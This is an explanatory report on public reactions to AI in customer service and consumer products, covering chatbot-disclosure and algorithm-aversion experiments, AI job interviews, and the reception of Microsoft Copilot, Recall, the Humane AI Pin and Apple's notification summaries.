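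Several changes to the machine or the message seem to reduce the penalty for disclosure. Xu and colleagues gave their chatbot interjections and filler words, which raised the drivers' probability of responding by more than 5.6% and their intention to accept an order by more than 10.1%. Results improved even when the chatbot also disclosed that it was a machine. De Cicco and colleagues found that disclosure did not reduce trust when the chatbot had a sociable manner. In the AT&T study of the 1990s, a robotic voice kept callers aware that they were talking to a machine but made them somewhat less satisfied. With the newer designs, the company tells customers that the caller is a machine but then makes that easy to forget, which partly defeats the purpose of telling them.

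The best moment for disclosure probably depends on whether the customer can leave. De Cicco and colleagues found that disclosure lowered trust when it came during the chat, but not when it came beforehand. The drop was mainly among people who believed strongly that humans are superior to other species. This looks like the reverse of Luo's result, but De Cicco's participants had agreed to chat and would usually carry on, while Luo's customers could hang up as soon as they heard the word "chatbot". Early disclosure may therefore work well on a website where people have chosen to open a chat, and badly on a sales call.

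Companies can also explain what the AI did or why they used it. SERVSIG, a network of researchers who study services, describes four experiments with about 1,175 people in which disclosing AI's role in making an ad more clearly gave people more confidence in the process and a better opinion of the ad. This is consistent with the fall in clicks, because an ad with a clear notice can do better than one with a vague notice but worse than one with no notice.

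Grabe and Lübke (2025) registered a trial, *Justification for AI Use*, in which an AI would phone 8,000 customers of a large technology company to arrange appointments. Half would hear an extra sentence explaining the benefit to them, such as an earlier appointment. The registration describes giving everyone due for a call on the same day the same version. If the researchers did this, the trial compares at most 26 days rather than 8,000 independent customers, so a few unusually busy days could hide a modest effect or create a false one.

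## Experiments on choosing between a machine and a person

In most of the disclosure experiments, people learned they were dealing with a machine but could not ask for a person instead. Other researchers let people choose between the two and controlled how well each performed. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when someone prefers a human to a machine that does the job as well or better.

### Giving up on a machine that errs

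The term "algorithm aversion" comes from research on forecasting. Statistical formulas usually predict outcomes such as students' grades or patients' health more accurately than experts do, yet people often trust the expert more. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments designed to find out why.

In one experiment, 361 people played the part of business school admissions officers. They used real applications to estimate how well past students had done compared with their classmates, and a statistical model made estimates from the same information. Before the paid round, some participants saw 15 of the model's estimates next to the correct answers. Others made 15 estimates themselves and saw the answers, and others did both or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's estimates or their own would determine their pay for ten more students.

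People who had watched the model work were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it outperform them. Dietvorst and his colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person after the same mistake. For example, a driver may stop trusting her GPS after it picks a slow route, though she will usually still trust her own judgment after making the same error.

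In most of these experiments, participants chose between the model and their own judgment, so overconfidence could explain part of the result. But the aversion also appeared when the alternative was a stranger's estimates. If customers react the same way, one bad chat could put them off chatbots for longer than one bad phone call would put them off human employees.

People are much more willing to use an imperfect model if they can adjust its forecasts slightly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict high school students' results on a math test, and told them that a model they could use was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and they changed the forecasts by less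 than 5 percentiles on average.

In another experiment, people were about as willing to use the model when they could make only very small adjustments as when they could make larger ones. This supports the idea that people reject machines partly because they lose control. A phone menu that lets callers press zero at any time also gives them some control, which may make them more willing to try it. The comparison isn't exact, because a caller who presses zero abandons the machine, while these participants corrected it.

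Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported the opposite result, that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. Both findings could be right if, as Dietvorst and his colleagues had suggested, people trust an algorithm until they see it make mistakes. On that view, customers learned to dislike machines from the ones they had used.

### A fast chatbot or a queue for a person

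Customers choosing between a machine and a person usually have to weigh a shorter wait against a lower chance of getting their problem solved. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, asked 400 people about a recent contact with a company. Among chatbot users, 77-79% had waited less than a minute, compared with 24-33% of people who dealt with an employee. But chatbots had solved 34-42% of the problems, compared with 79-87% for employees.

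In the researchers' experiment on this trade-off, participants chose between two ways of getting a request resolved. They could wait in line for a live agent, who always succeeded, or start immediately with a chatbot and, if it failed, wait in line for a live agent.

Suppose that each stage takes 20 seconds. The live agent takes 40 seconds, including the wait. The chatbot takes 20 seconds if it succeeds and 60 if it fails, so with a success rate of 50% it also takes 40 seconds on average. Above 50% it saves time on average, which is the same condition as for the phone caller earlier. Each participant made 33 choices, with different success rates and waiting times, and then had to sit through three of them, picked at random, before getting paid, so a careless answer could make them wait longer.

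A person who avoids the chatbot here may dislike machines, the risk of a long wait, or being passed from one server to another. Kagan and his colleagues separated these reasons by running three versions of the experiment with different participants. The average times were the same in all three.

| Version | What participants chose between | Possible reasons to avoid the two-stage option |
|---|---|---|
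| Certain, no labels | Two unnamed options, one of which always had two stages | Being passed on |
| Uncertain, no labels | Two unnamed options, one of which might need a second stage | Being passed on, risk |
| Uncertain, with labels | A "live agent" and a "chatbot" | Being passed on, risk, dealing with a machine |

Someone who cared only about time would have chosen the two-stage option in half of the decisions. In the version with no risk and no labels, participants chose it about 41% of the time when the waits were short and 39% when they were twice as long, so they were giving up time to avoid a transfer. They chose it even less often when risk was added. Kagan and colleagues call the combined dislike of transfers and risk "gatekeeper aversion", because the first server stands between the customer and someone who can certainly help.

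Adding the labels had a much smaller effect, lowering use of the chatbot by 0 to 10 percentage points depending on the decision. This drop was statistically significant only for the longer waits. When the chatbot was the faster option, participants chose it 10 to 70 points less often than they would have if they had only wanted to save time, and most of that shortfall was present even without the labels.

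Two smaller tests varied only the label. When a chatbot and a live agent took the same time and always succeeded, 56 of 113 people chose the live agent. When both failed half the time and then passed the customer on to a second live agent, 49 of 100 people chose to start with a person. People therefore showed no more dislike of starting with a machine than with a person, but the groups were too small to rule out a preference of several percentage points, and the label effect in the main experiment was no larger than that.

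The "live agent" in all these tests was really a program with a different picture and prompts. In a later experiment, research assistants played the live agent and chatted with participants in real time, which reduced use of the chatbot by another 7 percentage points. Some participants may have wanted a person's company more than they wanted to avoid a machine.

In another version, participants held down a button while dealing with the "live agent" and pressed keys when prompted by the "chatbot". Use of the chatbot fell by 10 points, which Kagan and colleagues also count as algorithm aversion. That is less convincing, because no person was involved and participants may have found it easier to hold down one button.

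### Getting more people to try the chatbot

Kagan and colleagues also tested ways to make people more willing to use the chatbot. One was to display the average total time for each option. This raised the chatbot's share by up to 20 points when waits were longer, but had no significant effect when they were short. Some of the apparent dislike of the chatbot therefore probably came from difficulty working out the total times.

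The researchers also compared a chatbot that said when it couldn't solve a problem with one that always offered a solution, right or wrong. With short waits, people chose the first chatbot about 5 to 10 percentage points more often than the second when the chatbot was the faster option. With longer waits, there was almost no difference.

A third remedy was to let customers move ahead in the line for a person if the chatbot had failed to help them. The researchers found that people used the chatbot more when the wait after a failure was shorter, though they did not test the priority policy on a real line. Using a model of customers' choices based on the experimental data, they estimated that the policy would cut a company's staffing costs by 11.5-14.7%. Combining all three remedies could save up to 19.7%.

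Companies could use the display and the priority line without improving their chatbots. That may help customers when the chatbot is faster on average, but a company could also use a favorable average to steer people with unusual problems toward a chatbot that is unlikely to help them. The published version of the paper, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, warns that a company adding a chatbot has to reconsider its whole service process, including staffing and queues.

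Unlike real customers, participants in the experiment had no actual problem, knew the exact chance of failure and spent an average of 40 or 80 seconds on each request. A customer with a disputed bill doesn't know how likely the chatbot is to help, and may expect it to fail because of her last attempt. Participants who had used chatbots before chose the chatbot more often than those who hadn't, but this does not prove that experience makes people more willing to use chatbots, because people who dislike them tend to avoid them.

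### Angry customers and a chatbot called Jamie

Kagan's participants were presumably calm, unlike many people who contact a company. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) asked whether a human-like chatbot helps or hurts when the customer is already angry.

The researchers began with 461,689 chats between a phone company's customers and its chatbot in one European country in 2016 and 2017. The chatbot had a woman's name, a cartoon face and a profile page with its likes and dislikes. All customers met the same character, so the researchers took a customer's use of its name as a sign that the customer was treating it as a person. Among customers whose messages contained angry words, those who used the name more gave lower ratings, but using the name made no significant difference among customers who showed no anger.

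This evidence is fairly weak because customers rated only 7.5% of the chats and seldom used the chatbot's name, and some may have typed it in exasperation after the chatbot had failed them. The researchers therefore ran four experiments in which they controlled both the customer's anger and the chatbot's appearance.

In the first of these, 197 people imagined that a camera they had bought for a trip had arrived broken. Half read a version meant to make them angry, with a late delivery, time on hold and repeated transfers between employees. Participants then chatted with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", who had a face and wrote as "I". Both followed the same script, which ended with a promise that an employee would contact them.

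Angry participants gave Jamie 2.09 stars out of five on average and the automated center 2.58. Participants who had read the calmer version rated Jamie slightly higher than the center, at 3.44 against 3.16, but the difference was not significant. In a parallel experiment with a sad story, people preferred Jamie, at 2.53 against 1.90, so a bad mood in general doesn't explain why angry participants rated the automated center higher.

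The harm can extend to customers' opinion of the company. In another experiment, angry participants rated the company 4.28 out of 7 after an inconclusive chat with Jamie and 5.06 after the same chat with the automated center. When the chatbot clearly answered their questions, its appearance made no significant difference. In a further experiment, angry participants were less willing to buy the camera after chatting with Jamie.

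Crolic and her colleagues think that a face and a name lead people to expect too much. Before the chat, participants expected Jamie to be more capable than the automated center (5.50 versus 4.94 on a seven-point scale). Afterwards they rated the two about equally. Jamie had disappointed participants more whether or not they were angry, but only the angry ones seemed to punish the company for it.

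The statistical support for that last step is weak, because the effect of expectations on willingness to buy did not differ significantly between angry and calm participants. But the final experiment supports the general idea. When Jamie told angry customers "I'm just a bot" and warned them not to get their hopes too high, they no longer expected more from Jamie than from the automated center, and Jamie's disadvantage disappeared.

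This may help explain some of the reactions to Clippy. The woman who told Salon that its winking and grinning felt like a slap in the face was already annoyed when she clicked Help. The students in the Georgia Tech experiments, whose ratings did not depend on whether the assistant had a face, had no reason to be angry. Clippy's character may have infuriated people who were stuck but been harmless or even pleasant for those who were just curious about a feature.

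It also suggests that designers should not use the same character everywhere. Filler words helped the chatbot that offered work to Chinese truck drivers, but those drivers had no complaint. On a refund line, a plain system that solves the problem, or quickly finds someone who can, may do better than one with a name and a friendly persona. The character probably matters little if the system solves the problem reliably.

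### Job interviews with an AI

The experiments so far mostly used imaginary problems or artificial waits. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied job applicants, who had much more at stake. From March to June 2025, a recruitment company in the Philippines received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs. The researchers randomly assigned 67,056 of them to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent called Anna, or a choice between the two.

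Anna was built on a language model and did all its interviews by phone. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Human recruiters also did most of their interviews by phone, but they met face to face with people who had applied at one of the company's offices. Applicants knew that, whoever interviewed them, a human recruiter would later review the interview and their test results and decide whether to offer them a job.

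| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications assigned | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The AI did better on all three outcomes, although the company's recruiters had mostly expected it to do the same or worse. Its interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five for the human recruiters, so the people deciding whom to hire had more information. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

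Applicants did not seem to resent the AI. They rated their likelihood of recommending the company to a friend at an average of 8.97 out of 10 after an AI interview and 8.84 after a human one, which is not a significant difference. They found the conversation with the AI less natural, but only 3.3% felt the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 6.0% of those who spoke to a recruiter. Only 14% of the applicants invited to take this survey completed it, so the ratings may not represent everyone.

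The transcripts also show that applicants ended 5% of the AI interviews because they did not want to talk to a machine. Another 7% had technical problems. The 5% is small compared with the lost sales that Luo found when a chatbot disclosed that it was a machine, but applicants had more to lose by hanging up, since they risked missing a chance at a job rather than just a sales call.

When applicants could choose, 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI. This is the most striking result for anyone who thinks that people always want a human, but the choice was not between equally convenient options. Applicants could speak to the AI at whatever time suited them, even right after the invitation, while a recruiter had to find a free slot. "The attractiveness of AI is that it's always available," Jabarian says in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*

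The procedure may also have favored the AI. If an applicant did not respond to the offer of a choice, the AI phoned her, explained how it worked and asked her to choose. Among applicants who came to an office, where a recruiter asked them in person, 69% chose the AI, compared with 82% of those who applied remotely. Even so, 65% of the surveyed applicants who expected AI to affect them badly at work chose it.

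Applicants who chose the AI had somewhat lower scores on the language and reasoning tests. Stronger candidates may have thought they could impress a person, or weaker ones may have felt less embarrassed in front of a machine, but the experiment does not show which.

Other applicants have been less willing to talk to an AI. *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI interviews on a recruiting platform, advertised four real jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview. Only 1,108, about a quarter, completed it. But the interview took 30 to 40 minutes, twice as long as a full interview in the Philippines, and applicants could not choose a human interviewer instead. Some of those who did not complete it may have objected to the time and effort, or lost interest in the job.

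The recruitment company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the company after the experiment ended. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, cautions that the results come from one provider, one labor market and one type of job.

### How a job interview differs from a service call

A job interview, like a customer service call, is a spoken conversation with a stranger who represents a company, and much of what the stranger says is routine. The experiment therefore shows that a large majority of people will accept, and even choose, a machine in a job that people used to do. If people generally disliked this as much as many surveys suggest, more of them should have refused.

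A job applicant mainly answers questions, while a customer needs the company to do something. The interviewer already knows what the company wants to ask, but a service agent has to work out the problem from what may be a vague description, and may lack the authority to fix it. If an AI interviewer misses a topic, the recruiter has less information. A customer can end up with the wrong bill if an AI service agent misunderstands a billing dispute.

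The applicant also doesn't have to worry about waiting in a second phone queue or explaining herself again, because a person reviews every interview afterward. In Kagan's terms, the AI comes first but does not block access to a person. This may be why many people who would press zero on a phone menu would be happy to talk to Anna.

The randomized experiment on Taobao is closer to ordinary customer service, but its customers had not chosen the AI, and it could not isolate their feelings about machines. A better test would randomly assign customers to a good AI agent or an equally good employee, check whether each problem was solved, and let the same customers choose between an AI and a person the next time they needed help.

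### When a dislike of machines remains

In Kagan's experiments, most of the reluctance to use a machine disappears once it is as fast and reliable as a person, because using it no longer carries a greater risk of failure or a transfer. The remaining reluctance seems to depend on what the user wants from the conversation.

People may want an adviser who shares their tastes. Logg and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people relied more on friends than on recommendation software for books, movies and jokes. People who imagined being patients also followed a doctor's advice to have an operation more often than a computer's. A friend may know someone's sense of humor better than software does, so people may have relied on friends partly because their recommendations were better. The medical result is harder to explain this way, but patients may also want someone who can be held responsible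 for the decision.

In other situations, people would rather not deal with a person. UX Psychology's *Do users prefer chatbots over humans* reports experiments by Jin, Walker and Reczek in which shoppers buying embarrassing products responded better to a clearly identified chatbot than to a human agent. Someone ordering treatment for an intimate complaint, for example, may be relieved not to discuss it with a person. The lower rate of reported discrimination in Jabarian and Henkel's study also suggests that some people feel less judged by a machine.

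Customers may also object to the company's reasons for using a machine. Kagan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Castelo and others, which found that customers dislike service bots partly because they think companies use bots to cut costs at the customer's expense. Making a bot as fast and as good as a person would not fully resolve that complaint, because the company would still keep the wages it saved, but lowering the price might.

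Luo's sales calls are still the clearest case of people disliking a machine that performed as well as a person, but the customers had not asked for those calls. Customers with a simple question have much less reason to refuse a machine if it answers equally well and they can still reach a person.

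## Consumer products sold as AI since 2023

Since 2023, companies have added AI to software that hundreds of millions of people already used, and have sold new devices with AI as the main attraction. People who own a Windows PC, for example, often learn about a new AI feature when an update adds it. Several of these products failed publicly. Chatbots gained more than a billion users over the same period, so a general dislike of AI can't explain the failures.

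### Copilot in Windows and Office

Microsoft launched Copilot, its AI assistant for consumers, in 2023. The user clicks a button and types a request in ordinary language, and a language model answers the question, drafts the text or summarizes the document. This is close to the office guru that Sinofsky's team wanted in the 1990s, and language models handle vague questions far better than anything Microsoft had then. Microsoft put Copilot in Word and Excel, and in small Windows programs such as Photos, Notepad and the Snipping Tool, which takes screenshots.

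THE Journal's *Microsoft Scales Back Copilot Integrations in Windows 11* (2026) describes months of complaints about buggy updates, unwanted AI features and how Microsoft seemed to care more about Copilot than Windows. Windows Central, a news site for Windows users, reported that many thought AI had left Windows "bloated". These complaints were mostly about how much AI Microsoft had added and where, and less about wrong answers.

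Rob Helm, an analyst who follows Microsoft for its business customers, writes in *Windows 11 To Get a 2026 AI Tax Break* (2026) that every product group at Microsoft had to promote the company's AI strategy, which he calls an "AI tax". If he is right, Microsoft added some of the Copilot buttons because it wanted people to try Copilot, whether or not anyone using Notepad needed it.

Microsoft changed course on March 20, 2026. In *Our commitment to Windows quality* (2026), Pavan Davuluri, who runs the company's Windows division, promised to reduce "unnecessary Copilot entry points", starting with the Snipping Tool, Photos, Notepad and Widgets (a panel of news and weather). Microsoft also dropped plans to put Copilot in notifications and the Settings app. By May 1, according to its *Windows quality update* (2026), it had removed the "Ask Copilot" button from the Snipping Tool and Photos and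 replaced Notepad's Copilot icon with the label "Writing Tools".

The removals continued into the autumn. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft will remove the Copilot shortcut from the Teams chat list*, reported that Microsoft would make this change to Teams, its work chat program, in October. Claessens (2026), in *Microsoft continue de faire le tri dans Windows 11*, reported that Microsoft would remove eight AI commands from File Explorer, the program for browsing files.

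Microsoft mostly removed Copilot buttons and kept the functions. Notepad still rewrites text, and the File Explorer commands remain available elsewhere in Windows. At a Berlin trade show in September, Microsoft said it wanted to build AI more deeply into Windows (Claessens, 2026, *Microsoft veut moins de boutons Copilot dans Windows 11*). The same month, *The AI built for work* (Rubino, 2026) described a unified Copilot as the core of the company's long-term AI strategy. Microsoft had resumed installing the Copilot app automatically in June (Marks, 2026, *Microsoft is quietly reinstalling Copilot on Windows 11*).

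Microsoft removed Copilot from some places for reasons unrelated to complaints. In *Microsoft removes in-app Copilot Chat features for non-licensed users*, Purdue University told staff and students that people without a paid license would lose Copilot inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote from April 15, 2026. Microsoft was doing this to sell Copilot to their employers, so it presumably thought some people wanted it.

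The feedback behind the March announcement also came largely from Windows Insiders, volunteers who test early versions of Windows. They know a lot about the software and may dislike extra features more than most people do. Copilot was one of seven items on Davuluri's list of immediate changes, which also included a movable taskbar and fewer forced restarts. People annoyed by slow, buggy software may have been angrier about Copilot because they thought Microsoft should have spent the time fixing Windows.

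### Paying for Copilot

Copilot also made Office more expensive for some home users. On October 31, 2024, Microsoft added it to the Australian home versions of Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel. The Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159 a year, and the Family plan rose from A$139 to A$179.

A year later Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, sued Microsoft for allegedly misleading about 2.7 million subscribers. It alleges that Microsoft's emails told them they could either accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. A third option, a "Classic" plan with the old features at the old price, appeared only after subscribers selected "Cancel subscription" and continued to the next page. If all 2.7 million renewed at the higher price, they would pay between A$108 million and A$135 million more a year.

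In an email to subscribers, Microsoft apologized for "falling short of our standards", according to The Nightly's *Microsoft offers refunds to 3 million Australians after AI subscription confusion*. People who switched to a Classic plan before the end of 2025 could get a refund of the extra money they had paid since November 30, 2024.

The dispute has since spread to Italy and Britain. Subscription Insider's *UK CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Price Changes* reports that Italy's competition authority opened a case in June 2026, partly over whether moving subscribers to the more expensive plan by default had limited their choice. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its case on July 27. The CMA's case page, *Microsoft* (2026), says the authority has made no finding and plans its next update by the end of the year. The Australian court had not ruled when the British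 case opened.

Subscribers who never used Copilot still paid for it, and they could resent that without disliking AI. The ACCC believes many would have chosen the Classic plan if they had known about it. The share who switched after Microsoft emailed them about it would be better evidence of how much home users valued Copilot than the complaints that prompted the investigation. Even that share would make Copilot look more popular than it was, since some people ignore such emails and leave their subscription as it is.

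In 2024 Microsoft used a new assistant to justify a higher price, whereas in 2001 it had helped to sell Office XP by promising to remove Clippy.

### Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on May 20, 2024, as a reason to buy a Copilot+ PC, its name for computers with a chip that can run AI without an internet connection. The company promised users a "photographic memory" of everything they had seen on the screen. Recall took a snapshot of the screen every few seconds, and AI on the computer analyzed the snapshots so that the user could search them or scroll through a timeline. Someone who had seen a blue sofa online a week earlier could find it again without remembering the shop's name.

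Recall's record of a user's activity would also be valuable to a thief. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) stressed that snapshots stayed on the computer, that Microsoft never received them and that users could pause or delete them. But Ars Technica's *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* (2024) reported that the early version kept the record in a plain text database that was "trivially easy to steal". Anyone who obtained it could read weeks of the user's activity.

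Within three weeks of the announcement, Microsoft turned Recall off by default, encrypted the search database and required users to prove who they were before opening the timeline. On June 13, five days before the planned release, it postponed Recall for everyone except Windows Insiders. Microsoft released it generally in April 2025.

Researchers still dispute whether Windows Recall is safe. According to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*, a researcher who had broken into the first version got into the new one with an ordinary Windows login. Microsoft replied that the feature was working as designed. Fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs can run Recall, so most people who object to it have never had it on their own computer.

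None of the five causes neatly fits the objection to Recall. Loss of control comes closest, because the first version would have recorded people who had not asked for it. Recall didn't interrupt anyone, give bad advice or take over a human job. Security researchers had also tested a working copy, so their criticism was better founded than a guess about how a product might feel.

Microsoft is now trying a milder version of Recall. Simões (2026), in *Windows 11 tem novo Recall e desta vez não vai espiar nada*, reported in October that a new tool in testing resembled Recall but no longer monitored the user. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* describes a more limited alternative called Context Vault and quotes someone who had "literally never" wanted a tool like Recall "or this version of it". Monitoring may not be the only problem, since that commenter may simply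 have had no use for either tool.

### Clippy and Copilot compared

| | Office Assistant | Copilot in Windows and Office | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | On until 2001, then off | Buttons present in many programs; app installed automatically on some PCs | On in the first plan; off by default since June 2024 |
| Turning it off | A setting that many people never found; faults sometimes undid it | Depends on the feature; company administrators can uninstall the app under set conditions | User can decline it, pause it, exclude programs and delete snapshots |
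| Interruption | Unrequested tips from a moving character | Mostly buttons that wait for a click, with some pop-ups in Office | None; it runs in the background and shows an icon |
| Usefulness | Good with typed questions, poor with unrequested tips | Varies between programs | Some of Microsoft's own testers liked it for finding web pages and slides |

Copilot interrupts people less than Clippy did. Office Watch complains about pop-ups in Word and Excel, but in Windows, Copilot appears mostly as buttons, which disturb users about as little as Word's forgotten yellow bar did. People seem to have minded that Microsoft kept adding these buttons to programs they had been happy with. If interruption had been the main cause of their anger, a button in Notepad should have attracted almost none.

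Like Clippy, Copilot could appear without the user asking for it, because Microsoft installed the app automatically on some computers. Barrientos reports in *AI Fatigue* that company administrators can now uninstall the app, but only under certain conditions. Sources at Microsoft told Windows Central that the AI features remaining in Windows will be optional.

Some people doubt such promises. When Microsoft said that Copilot in the Windows search box would be optional, TechRadar's *Microsoft plans two big interface changes for Windows 11* quoted the reply "Opt-in always becomes opt-out later". That is too cynical as a general rule, since Recall changed from opt-out to opt-in. But people who had found the Copilot app on their PC without asking for it, or a more expensive plan on their bill, had some reason to be suspicious.

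Usefulness is harder to compare. Microsoft's posts about removing buttons give no figures for how many people clicked the buttons or found them useful. The Teams shortcut opened a stripped-down version of Copilot, according to Endicott, so anyone who tried Copilot there got worse help than the full product could give. In 1997, many users likewise judged the Office Assistant by its tips and never learned that it was good at answering questions.

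### The Humane AI Pin

The American startup Humane sold the Ai Pin, a small computer worn on the chest that was meant to do many of a phone's jobs without a screen. The wearer spoke to it to ask a question, make a call or send a message, and it could project text onto the wearer's palm. It relied on Humane's servers for almost everything. Fortune (2025) reports that Humane raised $230 million from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Marc Benioff, who later dismissed Copilot as the new Clippy.

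Humane's AI Pin went on sale in April 2024 to terrible reviews. Marques Brownlee, one of the most popular technology reviewers on YouTube, called it one of the worst products he had ever tested. He found it slow and unreliable, with a very short battery life, and thought it did nothing better than a smartphone. In June the company recalled the charging case over a fire risk.

Wareable, a site about wearable technology, reports that Humane had sold around 10,000 pins by August. At $700 each, that comes to about $7 million, or 3% of what the company had raised. In February 2025 HP bought Humane's assets for $116 million, and sales of the pin stopped immediately.

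Calls, messages and AI features stopped working on existing pins on February 28, though TechSpot notes that owners could still check the battery level. Only people whose pin had shipped on or after November 15, 2024, could get a refund, so the earliest customers got nothing. Consumer Reports' *Should Humane’s Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* explains that it is unclear under US law how long a company must support a connected device, though buyers of a $699 pin probably didn't expect it to stop working after a few months.

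Poor performance explains the AI Pin's failure better than it explains the complaints about Copilot. Nobody had to buy the pin, and it answered only when its owner spoke to it. Its name included "AI", but a great many people asked ChatGPT the same questions on phones they already owned.

But price may have mattered as much as quality. The pin cost $988 in the first year, including its $24 monthly subscription. At $100 it might have found more buyers despite being slow and unreliable, and at full price even a good pin would have been hard to sell as a second phone. Most people never tried it, so judgments of its performance come from reviewers and a few thousand owners.

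### Apple's summaries of news alerts

In autumn 2024 Apple added AI summaries of notifications to its newer iPhones as part of Apple Intelligence, its name for a group of AI features. A language model on the phone condensed several alerts from the same app into a line or two, to help the owner decide faster whether to open them. It summarized all kinds of alerts, including headlines that news organizations had carefully written to fit on a small screen.

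In December 2024 the BBC complained to Apple that an AI-written summary shown under the BBC's name contained the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of an American health insurer, had shot himself. Another summary named the darts player Luke Littler world champion before he had played the final. Apple first promised to make it clearer that AI had written the summaries. In January 2025 it suspended them for news and entertainment apps and put the rest in italics.

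Publishers complained the loudest, and they had more to complain about than readers did. Suppose one summary in 1,000 is badly wrong. A reader who gets ten a day will get a bad one about every three months and may not notice it. But if a publisher's alerts produce ten summaries a day on each of a million phones, 10,000 false headlines will appear under its name every day. Publishers also had not chosen to use the feature and could not switch it off.

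A mistake of this kind also removes most of the benefit for the reader. A summary saves her a few seconds only if she trusts it enough not to open the original alert. A wrong suggestion in a writing program does less harm, because the writer can see that it is wrong before she accepts it.

Apple brought the news summaries back with iOS 26 in September 2025, but users now had to turn them on. Microsoft had made the same change to Recall. A notice warned that the summary could change the meaning of a headline. Apple also made the AI label more prominent, so it evidently thought people needed a reason to be careful and was less worried that the label would put them off.

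### Taking the AI label off

Some computer makers now play down AI in their advertising. In January 2026, at the CES consumer electronics show in Las Vegas, Dell's head of product, Kevin Terwilliger, told PC Gamer that consumers weren't buying computers for their AI. He thought the term "AI" probably confused them more than it helped. Dell's new computers still contained chips designed for AI.

The Copilot+ PC name is also being used less. Slashdot's *Is Microsoft Quietly Killing Off Its 'Copilot+ PC' Brand?* (2026) quotes Windows Central as saying that more and more manufacturers had dropped the name over two years, and that none of the Surface computers Microsoft launched in 2026 used it in their names. Giret's *Microsoft and its PC Partners Are Phasing Out the "Copilot+" Brand* (2026) also found that Microsoft had not used the name to market its latest Surface models. The computers still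 had to meet the same technical standard.

The label Terwilliger described was closer to useless than harmful. In the experiments, by contrast, the words "artificial intelligence" made people less willing to buy a television. A manufacturer has limited space on a box and will prefer a phrase that sells computers, such as one about longer battery life. Windows Central blames the decline of the Copilot+ name on Recall's security problems. If that is right, one bad product damaged the name and would have damaged any other name in its place.

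Microsoft still uses the AI label where it thinks it will help. In August 2026 it changed the name of the Microsoft 365 Roadmap, the web page that lists planned changes to its office software, to the "AI at Work" roadmap (Parmar, 2026, *Microsoft's latest AI rebrand beats its own history of terrible rebrands*). Microsoft may believe that the label appeals to managers who buy software for a whole company, even if it does little for someone choosing a laptop.

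Notepad could provide a better test. Microsoft replaced the Copilot icon with "Writing Tools" and says the new label describes the feature more clearly. If many more people used the feature afterwards, the Copilot name may have put them off, or they may just not have known what the icon did.

Some people object to AI itself. When a Microsoft executive mentioned that AI had helped the Windows design team, people reacted angrily on social media. TechRadar's *Windows 11 cuts back some AI features* quotes the comment "This is how Linux goes mainstream", referring to a free rival of Windows. Designers' use of AI doesn't add any buttons to users' screens, so this anger can't be about interruption. It may reflect worries about designers' jobs or the quality of their work, but a few comments aren't enough to tell how many people share it.

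### The products people took up

OpenAI reported in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) that it had 1.2 billion weekly users across its products. Its chatbot ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, as PPC Land reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026).

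These numbers are strong evidence against the idea that most people refuse to use anything called AI. They are weaker evidence of whether people like it. But continued use is better evidence of satisfaction with a chatbot than with a phone menu, because someone who dislikes ChatGPT, unlike a caller, can use a rival, an ordinary search engine or nothing at all.

Copilot ran on OpenAI's models for most of this period, so its underlying technology was much the same as ChatGPT's, yet people eagerly took up ChatGPT and complained about Copilot. One obvious difference is that people went to ChatGPT when they had a question, whereas Copilot appeared in programs they had opened for another reason. People can also avoid ChatGPT completely by not visiting it, but if they ignore a Copilot button they still see it, and in Australia they may have paid for it.

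Copilot and ChatGPT are hard to compare directly. ChatGPT came first and became better known, and Microsoft built different instructions and limits around the models. Satisfied Copilot users also have little reason to write to a technology site about a button, and angry ChatGPT users can leave without asking OpenAI to remove anything.

Gemini fits the pattern less well. Many people downloaded the app or looked for it online, but Google also puts it on Android phones, where it has been replacing Google Assistant. Some of its billion monthly users may have opened it because it was the assistant on their phone. The monthly count also includes people who used Gemini once, by accident or out of curiosity, and it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's weekly count.

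So people do not always reject a product they didn't ask for. The difference between Gemini and Copilot may lie in what people expected. Phone owners already had an assistant, which Gemini replaced, but nobody had expected to find one in Notepad. Interruption does not explain the difference, because a phone assistant usually starts only when its owner presses a button or says its name, and Copilot also waited for people to press its buttons.

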